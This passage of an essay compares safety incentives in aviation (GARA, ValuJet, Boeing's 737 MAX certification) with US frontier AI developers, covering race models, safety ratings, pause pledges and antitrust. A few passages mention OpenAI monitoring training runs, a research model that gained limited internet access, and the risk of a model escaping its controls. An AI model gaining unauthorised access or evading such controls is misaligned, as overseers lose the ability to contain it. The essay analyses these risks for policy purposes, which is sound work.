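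The insurance also has to cover enough of the harm. Most New York taxis had only minimal coverage, so their owners could still gain by keeping assets out of victims' reach. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that a policy covering far less than the worst accident could, in theory, produce the best mix of firms. Requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets is less reliable. Che and Spier show that owners can borrow against a company's assets and take out the cash, leaving little for victims even if the company looks wealthy.

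Bonds are easiest to use when the damage is visible before the driller leaves. A regulator can check whether a well has been plugged, and an insurer can estimate the cost of plugging it. The industries that Ringleb and Wiggins studied were harder to insure because a worker's cancer might appear decades after the employer had closed and its policy had ended.

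## Aviation under lawsuits, open airline entry and delegated certification

Cessna, Piper and Beech built most of America's small planes. They were still in business decades after selling a plane, whereas a chemical company could dissolve before its workers fell ill. Thousands of the manufacturers' oldest models were still flying, and when one crashed, the victims' families could sue the company that built it. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA) ended most such lawsuits over planes older than 18 years.

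The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses aircraft designs and airlines, but the other pressures on companies differ across the industry. Lawsuits mattered most to makers of small planes. Since 1978, airlines have been free to choose their routes and fares. Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners, has few competitors and does much of the FAA's certification work on its own planes.

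### Lawsuits over forty-year-old planes

GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, covers civil flying outside the airlines. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 aircraft for such flying in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. By the end of 1986, Cessna and Beech had stopped most production of single-engine piston planes, the kind private pilots usually fly. Piper was in bankruptcy by 1991.

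Lawsuits became easier to win after 1963, when California's Supreme Court held companies liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and other states followed. According to an industry study cited by GAO, claims and legal defense cost $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986.

Lawyers call a manufacturer's exposure to lawsuits over its old products a liability tail. Suppose a company has 100,000 planes in use and lawsuits cost it an average of $200 per plane each year, or $20 million in total. If it sells 500 new planes a year, it has to add $40,000 to the price of each to recover the money. A new company with no planes in use can charge $40,000 less for a similar plane, even if the old company's designs are safer. In 1987, Cessna, Piper and Beech put their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built.

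However, a company that stops making planes is still liable for the ones it has already sold. Cessna stopped making piston planes in 1986 and then spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits for the next eight years, according to Rodriguez's *Tort Reform & GARA*. One suit involved a plane that was 47 years old. Stopping production saved Cessna only from lawsuits over future planes, a risk that a new company would also have faced. Liability for old planes better explains why Piper had trouble finding a buyer. Ed Bolen, a Senate aide who worked on the 1994 act, recalls in AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) that nobody knew how to value a company facing so many possible lawsuits.

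The slump also raised the cost per plane. In the example, the same $20 million would add only $4,000 to the price of each plane if the company sold 5,000 planes a year.

Most of the fall in sales came early. Production dropped from more than 17,000 planes in 1979 to about 2,600 in 1983, according to AVweb's *GARA*, an article by an aviation lawyer. Those years included two recessions, high interest rates and a jump in fuel prices. Manufacturers had also built too many planes in the late 1970s. Dealers bought planes to resell as prices rose, and flight schools stocked up because they expected the government to stop subsidizing lessons for veterans. A small plane can last more than 30 years, so the surplus competed with new planes long afterward. Production had also fallen by half in an earlier slump, between 1966 and 1970.

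Lawsuits therefore probably deepened and prolonged the collapse more than they started it. Some buyers still wanted cheaper planes. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more single-engine planes built at home from kits than new ones from the traditional manufacturers. Kit companies had few old planes in use and left much of the construction to the buyer, so they were less exposed to lawsuits.

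The lawsuits probably did not mainly punish bad designs. Beech studied 203 crashes that federal officials had investigated over four years and found that the officials had blamed none of them on a design or manufacturing defect. The company still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. But the study was Beech's own, and the best-known counterexample is a Beech plane, the V-tail Bonanza. Its tail sometimes broke in flight, usually killing everyone aboard, and critics say the company took more than 25 years to acknowledge the defect.

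Some responses to lawsuits may have made flying more dangerous. Peterman (1994), in *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment*, reports that manufacturers removed from their manuals advice on how a pilot without instrument training could get out of a cloud, after lawyers argued that it encouraged pilots to fly into clouds. Unison, which made ignition systems, held back an improved system because it feared that lawyers would use the new system as evidence against the old ones. At one engine maker, litigation costs from 1982 to 1992 averaged 51% of what the company spent on engineering for the same products.

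### Production and entry after the 1994 act

GARA applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying scheduled passenger services. Once a plane is 18 years old, people hurt in a crash generally can't sue its manufacturer. A new part starts its own 18-year period. People on the ground and patients on medical flights can still sue, and so can others if the manufacturer misled the FAA about safety.

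Lawsuits fell sharply. One large manufacturer told GAO it had about 80 open cases, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995, and Cessna opened a new factory for single-engine planes in 1996. Total shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, although prices kept rising.

GAO's panel of experts rated the act the biggest cause of the recovery in manufacturing, but three of the six experts worked for aviation associations. The economy was also booming, and companies had begun to buy shares in business jets instead of whole planes. Cessna had promised to return if the act passed, but state and local governments also gave it free land, tax relief and $20 million in cash.

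The act helped old companies immediately but did little for new ones. AVweb points out that a new manufacturer has to wait 18 years before the act protects any of its planes. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a dollar of liability 18 years from now is equivalent to about 18 cents today. The act also removed much of the cost advantage newcomers had over companies with thousands of old planes in use.

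Newcomers succeeded anyway. The Klapmeier brothers moved from selling airplane kits to building a factory-made plane certified by the FAA. Their company, Cirrus, equipped it with a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground. Bolen thinks the act probably encouraged them. In 2025, Cirrus delivered 797 planes, while Textron, which now owns Cessna and Beechcraft, delivered 639 (Shay, 2026).

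The market never returned to its old size. The manufacturers' association, GAMA, counted 1,782 new piston planes in 2025, compared with about 14,000 in 1978. If lawsuits over very old planes had been the main obstacle, sales should have recovered more than this in three decades, although manufacturers are still liable for each new plane for 18 years.

### Fewer accidents after owners lost the right to sue

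Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that planes had fewer accidents once their manufacturers were no longer liable for them. Tabarrok puts the fall at about 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

A change in liability usually affects both a product's manufacturer and its user, so researchers can't easily tell which of them caused a change in accidents. GARA let researchers separate the two, because a manufacturer could do little about a plane it had sold 18 years earlier, but the owner could still decide when to fly it and how carefully. Owners now had more reason to avoid a crash, since they and their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

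Helland and Tabarrok (2008), an earlier draft of the study, used records of American aircraft from 1982 to 2003. It compared the change in accidents among planes over 18 years old with the change among younger planes, allowing for each plane's model, year of construction and age. The older planes' yearly chance of an accident fell by about 0.08 percentage points from a base of 0.74%, or about 11%. Planes that turned 18 after the act passed showed a similar drop. The effect disappeared when the researchers treated 1987 as the year the act passed, so the drop was not just a result of planes reaching that age.

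Evidence on how people flew also suggests that owners and pilots became more careful. They retired old planes sooner, wore seat belts more and filed more flight plans. The draft estimated that night flying in planes without coverage fell by about two-thirds. Accidents that did not involve mechanical failure declined notably, which is consistent with pilots taking more care. GAO attributes more than two-thirds of accidents in small aircraft to pilot error.

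The study measured accidents per plane each year instead of per hour in the air, so some of the fall came from people flying less. The data on flying hours covered only two years after the act and weren't broken down by plane age.

The study also can't show whether manufacturers became less careful with new designs because their liability would now end after 18 years. The accident rate for general aviation fell from 10.67 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002. That is somewhat reassuring, but better equipment and training could have hidden the effect of slightly less careful design.

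### Airlines after 1978

For forty years, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each interstate route and what they could charge. It let in no new major airlines during that time. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls, so a new airline no longer had to show that a route needed it. It still had to meet the FAA's safety rules for planes, crews and maintenance.

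Dozens of airlines started up. People Express began flying in 1981, became one of the largest American airlines within a few years, then ran short of money and agreed in 1986 to sell itself to a rival. Older companies failed too, including Braniff in 1982 and both Eastern and Pan Am in 1991. After mergers between 2008 and 2013, four airlines carried about 80% of domestic passengers. The industry became concentrated despite free entry, partly because large airlines controlled gates and landing rights at busy airports.

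The rate of fatal crashes continued its long decline after 1978. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airliner had a crash that killed more than one person. Engines, navigation and training all improved, and the rate might have fallen faster under the old rules, so the decline can't be credited to deregulation. But the record does not support the fear that price competition would make flying more dangerous overall.

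Evidence is mixed on whether new airlines were more dangerous than established ones. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found in 1989 that passengers on the new jet airlines had a higher risk of death per flight, but the result depended on very few crashes. In the same year, Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no significant difference in safety between the two groups.

Profits may matter more than age. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits later had more accidents and near-accidents, especially if they were small. An airline short of cash might put off maintenance or hire less experienced pilots. It also has less future profit to lose, like a bank with a less valuable charter. But bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the correlation doesn't prove that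 low profits make an airline dangerous.

If Rose's explanation is right, bankruptcy is a poor way to remove unsafe airlines. A failing airline may keep flying for years before it closes, and it has the least money to spend on safety during those years.

### ValuJet and the speed of growth

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two old jets and had about 50 by early 1996. It kept costs down by buying used planes and paying outside companies for much of its maintenance.

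On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet flight crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed old oxygen generators from other ValuJet planes and packed them without the required safety caps. The generators started a fire in the flight's cargo hold.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, blamed SabreTech for the packing and ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractor. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold, and found that the agency had not adequately monitored ValuJet's maintenance. Three months before the crash, FAA staff had drafted a memo suggesting that ValuJet might need to be recertified. The FAA had started a special review of the airline but let it keep flying until June.

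The FAA had certified the company when it had two planes. That approval was weak evidence about the company once it had 50 planes, needed far more mechanics and had contractors in several cities. Licensing may work well at entry but fail to address the dangers of fast growth unless inspections grow with the company. After the crash, the FAA decided to monitor new airlines more closely during their first five years, and Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the agency's official duties.

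Passengers also avoided ValuJet, but the airline got around its bad reputation by buying a smaller airline, AirTran, in 1997 and taking its name.

### Boeing employees who certify Boeing's planes

It is much harder to enter the business of making large airliners than to start an airline. A new model costs billions of dollars to develop and takes years to certify. In 1997, Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its last American competitor in large passenger jets, which left Airbus as its only major rival.

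The FAA first certifies an airliner's design, and then someone has to check that each finished plane matches it and is safe to fly. The agency has never had enough engineers to do all this itself, so Congress lets it delegate much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. These employees run tests and approve documents on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them.

For decades, the FAA chose these employees individually, and they reported to FAA engineers. Under a system that the FAA created in 2005 and Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. The FAA supervised the unit as a whole. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

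Delegation uses the expertise of Boeing's engineers, who know its planes better than anyone at the FAA. Without delegation, planes might face a long queue or a less expert review. But an employee who finds a problem may have to delay a plane that their managers are in a hurry to sell.

### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and bad readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

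In October 2019, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA of the change. The team also found signs that Boeing had unduly pressured employees who did certification work.

Investigators for the House Transportation Committee went further in September 2020, blaming pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule, poor assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, which gave it a strong reason to play down the differences from older 737s. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the certification employees who responded reported undue pressure, and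 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

A committee appointed by the Transportation Department, however, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. FAA engineers might have accepted the same assumptions about pilots without delegation, but that would not explain the undue pressure or why important information about MCAS did not reach the agency.

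In late 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on the agency's behalf, and ordered an expert panel to review safety culture. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Its report, published in February 2024, described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many employees did not understand how the company's safety system worked or which channel to use to report a problem. Boeing had reorganized its certification unit to make retaliation harder, but the panel found that managers could still affect the pay and careers of the unit's employees.

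A month before the report came out, a panel covering an unused exit had blown off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Despite five years of intense scrutiny after the MAX crashes, workers at Boeing's factory had made the basic mistake of not reinstalling four bolts. Investigators later blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing and criticized the FAA's oversight.

Boeing is hard to reconcile with the idea that valuable charters make companies cautious. It could expect profits for decades, and the MAX crisis cost it more than $20 billion. A bank's owners are careful because a failure would end the bank, but Boeing was never likely to lose its place in the market. Airlines could not easily switch to Airbus, which had years of unfilled orders, and the FAA could hardly close the country's only maker of large airliners. High entry barriers protected Boeing from new companies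 but not from Airbus, so its managers faced competitive pressure but had little fear that Boeing would be replaced.

Boeing's case shows that strict certification and high entry barriers are not enough to maintain a good safety culture, but one company's history can't establish that licensing causes safety culture to decay. Airbus also operates behind high entry barriers, and European regulators also rely heavily on its engineers, but it has had no comparable scandal. Some former Boeing employees blame the merger with McDonnell Douglas, which they say made the company put its share price ahead of engineering.

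### Oversight of Boeing in 2026

The FAA has been returning some of the powers it took from Boeing. It took over the final checks on every new 737 MAX in 2019 and on the 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the agency let Boeing resume doing all the checks. The FAA also raised its limit on 737 MAX production in stages, from 38 planes a month to 47.

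Alternating weeks is a sensible test because it compares the company's judgment with the regulator's on the same kind of plane. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching the results, and a check on a finished plane can miss mistakes hidden inside it. The test also doesn't show whether an engineer would feel able to stop a new design that was behind schedule, which was closer to the problem with MCAS.

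The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. It has also kept some control over Boeing's growth. In November 2026, Boeing was preparing a new 737 production line but still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering planes from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

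## Frontier AI companies in the United States under few binding rules

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires an American company to get approval before it trains or releases a frontier model, whereas a new airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. Some state laws on frontier AI are in force, and people who believe a chatbot harmed them can sue. Otherwise, the pressure to be careful has come mostly from customers, investors, staff and the developers' own promises.

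"Few binding rules" describes the industry's first years better than the end of 2026, because the federal government has recently begun to intervene without a statute. In 2026, it told Anthropic to restrict access to two new models because of their hacking abilities. It also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of another model to "trusted partners", according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

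### A race between careful and careless developers

If nobody checks AI models before release, a careful company could lose to a careless one that moves faster. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this possibility with a model of two firms racing to dominate a market. In each round, a careful firm pays a cost c for safety work and moves at speed 1, while a careless firm pays nothing for safety and moves at a faster speed s. The firms also sell what they have built so far and split that round's benefit b in proportion to their speeds.

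| Firm | Its rival | Payoff per round | If b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | b/2 − c | 1 |
| Careful | Careless | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Careless | Careful | sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 |
| Careless | Careless | b/2 | 2 |

With these payoffs alone, no firm has a reason to be careful, since even two careless firms earn more than two careful ones. The full model adds a prize B for the first firm to finish, which the firms split if they tie. It also adds a possible disaster, in which a firm loses everything it has earned. The probability of disaster is p for a firm that is careless throughout and p/2 for one that is careless half the time.

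Suppose the prize is 10,000, a careful firm needs 100 rounds to finish, and p is 60%. Two careful firms average 51 a round each. A careless firm racing a careful one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, averaging about 61 a round after allowing for the risk of disaster, while its careful rival gets 0.6. Two careless firms average about 31 each. Each firm therefore earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, but two careless firms each earn less than two careful ones.

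Han and colleagues then let strategies spread through a population of 100 firms. From time to time, a firm compares its earnings with another firm's and may copy it, and it is more likely to do so when the gap is large. When the prize is big, careless firms take over, even though all would earn more if all were careful, in this range of risk:

1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless firms move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the range of risk is 33% to 78%. Above 33%, an industry of careful firms earns more than an industry of careless ones. The upper limit comes from comparing what each kind of firm wins in two races, one against a careful rival and one against a careless rival. The careful firm wins half a prize in total. The careless firm wins one and a half prizes and wins them faster, so care can spread only if the risk wipes out most of the careless firm's winnings.

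In Han and colleagues' model, firms become careful without regulation when the risk of disaster is above 78%. When it is below 33%, carelessness spreads and raises average earnings, so they advise against restricting it. But they count only the earnings of the racing firms. The limits stay the same in a version where the racers share the damage from a disaster, but that version also leaves out people with no stake in the race. If a disaster could hurt those people too, society would want care at risks well below 33%.

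Adding more firms to the race raises the upper limit, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless firm. This is an argument for having fewer developers. If the prize is so distant that ordinary sales matter more than winning it, careful firms do better than careless ones at the same 60% risk, as do firms that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, copying the rival does not help.

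People who play a similar game also react strongly to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched participants in pairs and set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. Careless choices were about equally common at 60% and 90%, although the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the risk was higher. A player's general attitude to risk also made no clear difference. Players were more likely to be careless just after their rival had been, and when they had fallen behind. These last two findings are tentative because the researchers had not planned the analysis behind them in advance.

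### Penalties and promises in the model

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models what happens when careful firms can punish careless ones. A careful firm can slow a careless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but loses some speed itself. When the penalty was severe enough to stop both firms, careful behaviour prevailed throughout the range from 33% to 78%. Weaker penalties worked in only part of that range.

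At risks below 33%, severe penalties that cost little to impose discouraged risk-taking that would have raised the firms' average earnings. Rewards for careful firms, such as shared research, avoided this problem but usually did less to reduce carelessness where it was harmful.

Voluntary promises can avoid some of these problems. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms that can agree to be careful before they race. The agreement takes effect only if both join, and firms are penalized for breaking it but not for openly refusing to join. In the model, most careful firms stopped being careful when a rival refused. Carelessness became rarer when risk was moderate, and firms could still take chances when it was low. When penalties were weak, however, some firms joined and then broke the agreement.

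### What the race leaves out

In these models, careless firms are always faster and the winner takes the whole prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such research, notes that several advanced AI systems might coexist and that companies could cooperate on safety tests. The models also keep the number of firms fixed, with no firms entering or failing, and firms adapt by copying each other.

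Every firm in the original model is equally likely to race every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead used networks in which a few firms had many rivals and most had few. Carelessness became much less common under almost all the conditions they tried. They suggest that regulators could change a whole industry by focusing on its best-connected firms. But their networks had at least 100 firms. The handful of American frontier developers all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

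Companies also compete for customers who dislike accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses. For example, rival travel agencies might use the same chatbot, and bad legal advice from it about a canceled booking would hurt an agency's reputation. An agency that pays for extra safety training lowers its own costs and can take business from the others. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

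The developer, however, may spend too little on safety. Suppose $5 million of safety training would save ten customers $1 million each. If bargaining over fees leaves the developer with 40% of the savings, it gains $4 million, which is less than the training costs, so it skips the training. A minimum safety standard can increase safety spending in Tsoy's model, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. The model can explain why a company would try to prevent everyday errors, such as a chatbot insulting customers, but it excludes catastrophes, so it can't explain why a company would delay a profitable AI system that might help someone build a weapon.

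### Computing power as a barrier to entry

The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Few other companies could afford to join them, even though no government office chose them.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It put the cost of computing for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about $40 million. Epoch AI spread the price of the chips over their working life in these figures, so a company that has to buy the chips up front needs far more money.

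Google and Meta could pay for chips with advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic needed larger partners, as many drug start-ups do. By the end of 2024, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion to Anthropic. These backers decided who could enter the market, much as a licensing office would, but they chose for commercial reasons and had no duty to check safety.

The cost of computing limits how many companies can compete, which should make the race safer according to the race model. But a few rivals can still compete intensely, as Boeing and Airbus did.

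Entering the market is much cheaper for companies that don't compete at the frontier. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so a new company can start from someone else's work. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported large differences in how safely leading models behaved when they acted on their own, with open-weight models doing worst. If that pattern holds, cheap entry may be adding less safe products to the market. But the tracker compared models rather than companies, and the same company can release both open-weight and closed models.

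### How the companies score on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of developers. Its July edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts set the grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute gave no company more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI.

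The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI and helped fund the race models by Han and colleagues. The index mostly grades what companies publish and promise, so a company that discloses more can outscore an equally safe one that discloses less. The index is therefore a rough measure of caution and a poor guide to how much harm a company will cause.

The same three companies were well ahead of the rest in the previous edition, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in December. Meta has since risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. These changes are adaptation, since the companies compared are the same.

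The leaders have also become more like the companies below them. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models. xAI and Mistral were already seeking military work.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

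On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment. It argued that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also questioned whether it made sense to make promises alone while competitors moved ahead quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

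Anthropic argues that if a careful company drops out, less careful ones gain its share of the market. Suppose the top three companies in the index have equal market shares. Their average score is 2.32. If Anthropic left and the other two split its customers, the average would fall to 2.15.

But Anthropic's choice can also affect its rivals' behavior. In the same example, the average would fall as much if Anthropic stayed and each of the three companies' scores dropped by 0.17 points. Whether the decision made AI safer depends partly on how much it encouraged others to relax their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do, but it doesn't show that one company's retreat caused another's.

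A pledge to be careful only while rivals are careful resembles the copying strategy in the race model, which did not stop carelessness in a short race. Anthropic's original promise also differed from the promises that worked in the models, because it did not depend on a rival's agreement and no one could penalize the company for withdrawing it. Withdrawing it mainly hurt Anthropic's reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had stopped trusting any AI company's safety commitments.

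### OpenAI pauses its training

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The pause followed a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

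OpenAI also introduced automated monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the training run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection.

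These pauses are evidence against a simple version of the race model, because a leading company slowed down and stayed near the front. But they were short, and OpenAI also had selfish reasons for them, since a model that escapes its controls could damage the company's own systems and reputation. In the race model, a firm becomes careful when its own risk is high enough. The pauses are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would accept a long delay to prevent harm that fell mainly on others.

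The monitoring may be a better test because it uses computing power continuously. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the amount in its title. If that computing power came out of training, and progress depended only on training compute, a rival without monitoring would progress 1.25 times as fast. The range in which careless firms win against their common interest would then run from 20% to 73%. A percentage of computing power burdens large and small developers about equally, unlike a fixed compliance cost.

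OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow it. A few days earlier, Anthropic had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause as long as its own safeguards held.

### Safety staff who leave

Safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

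David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and would slow down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Resignations can embarrass a company into improving, but they can also remove its strongest critics. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave an organization. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio nevertheless urged safety-minded staff to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The effect of their leaving probably depends on how easily a company can replace them and whether managers had been listening to them.

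Departing staff can also start new companies. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom were worried about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. If the index is a fair guide, this is the clearest case of selection improving the mix of American developers, but it added another competitor to the race. OpenAI itself began in 2015 partly because its founders did not want Google to control advanced AI.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

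The race models suggest that companies should make promises to each other and punish those who break them. American antitrust law makes that risky because it restricts agreements among competitors to limit output.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim may be hard to prove, because companies can say similar things in public without agreeing to anything. The lawsuit could still make the companies' lawyers wary of safety talks.

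An agreement between AI companies may violate antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could defend an agreement to share test results more easily than one to delay products.

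Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the companies could work on safety without one. OpenAI has said it will develop voluntary standards with other frontier companies, with or without government support. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

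Antitrust law reduced the number of new railroads in Massachusetts by exposing them to price wars. In AI, it could affect safety mainly by discouraging companies from making promises to each other, while leaving each company free to abandon promises it made on its own.

### Do customers, staff and investors reward care?

Careful companies can plausibly compete under few binding rules. The three highest-rated companies in the index also make the most capable public models, which suggests that care doesn't always put a company at a disadvantage. A business that builds on a model has reason to prefer one that won't leak its data or embarrass it. Skilled researchers can choose where they work, and a company that loses their trust may fall behind.

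Some investors have also funded cautious developers. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion that year even though it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

But success may lead to good ratings, rather than the reverse, because a rich company can afford a large safety team and a long risk report. Poorly rated companies have also raised a lot of money. xAI raised about $12 billion in 2024. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages, and less than a week later the Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

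Staff do not always side with caution either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale. Altman returned within five days. The board had not named safety as its reason, but the episode showed how little a board could do against staff and investors who wanted the company to carry on as before.

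Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list their shares on the stock market. A listing would require them to disclose more about their risks. It would also bring in shareholders who gain from fast growth but can lose no more than they invested, no matter how large a disaster is.

Customers can notice when a chatbot invents legal advice, but they can't see a small chance that a future model will escape control. A public tracker of dangerous behavior could help them notice more dangers, but only those that tests can reveal.

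### Companies that changed and companies that disappeared

Most of the safety changes described above happened inside companies that stayed in the market. Anthropic dropped a promise, OpenAI added monitoring, and Meta and xAI moved in opposite directions in the rankings. None of the five main American developers has closed or lost its place for being too careful or too careless.

Some smaller developers stopped competing independently, mostly for lack of money. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build its own models and a chatbot. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of its staff, including two of its three founders, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. A few months later, Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, and Google hired those of Character.AI. Adept's leaders said that continuing to build their own models would have meant spending much of their time raising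 money.

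## American frontier AI laws and proposals to license developers

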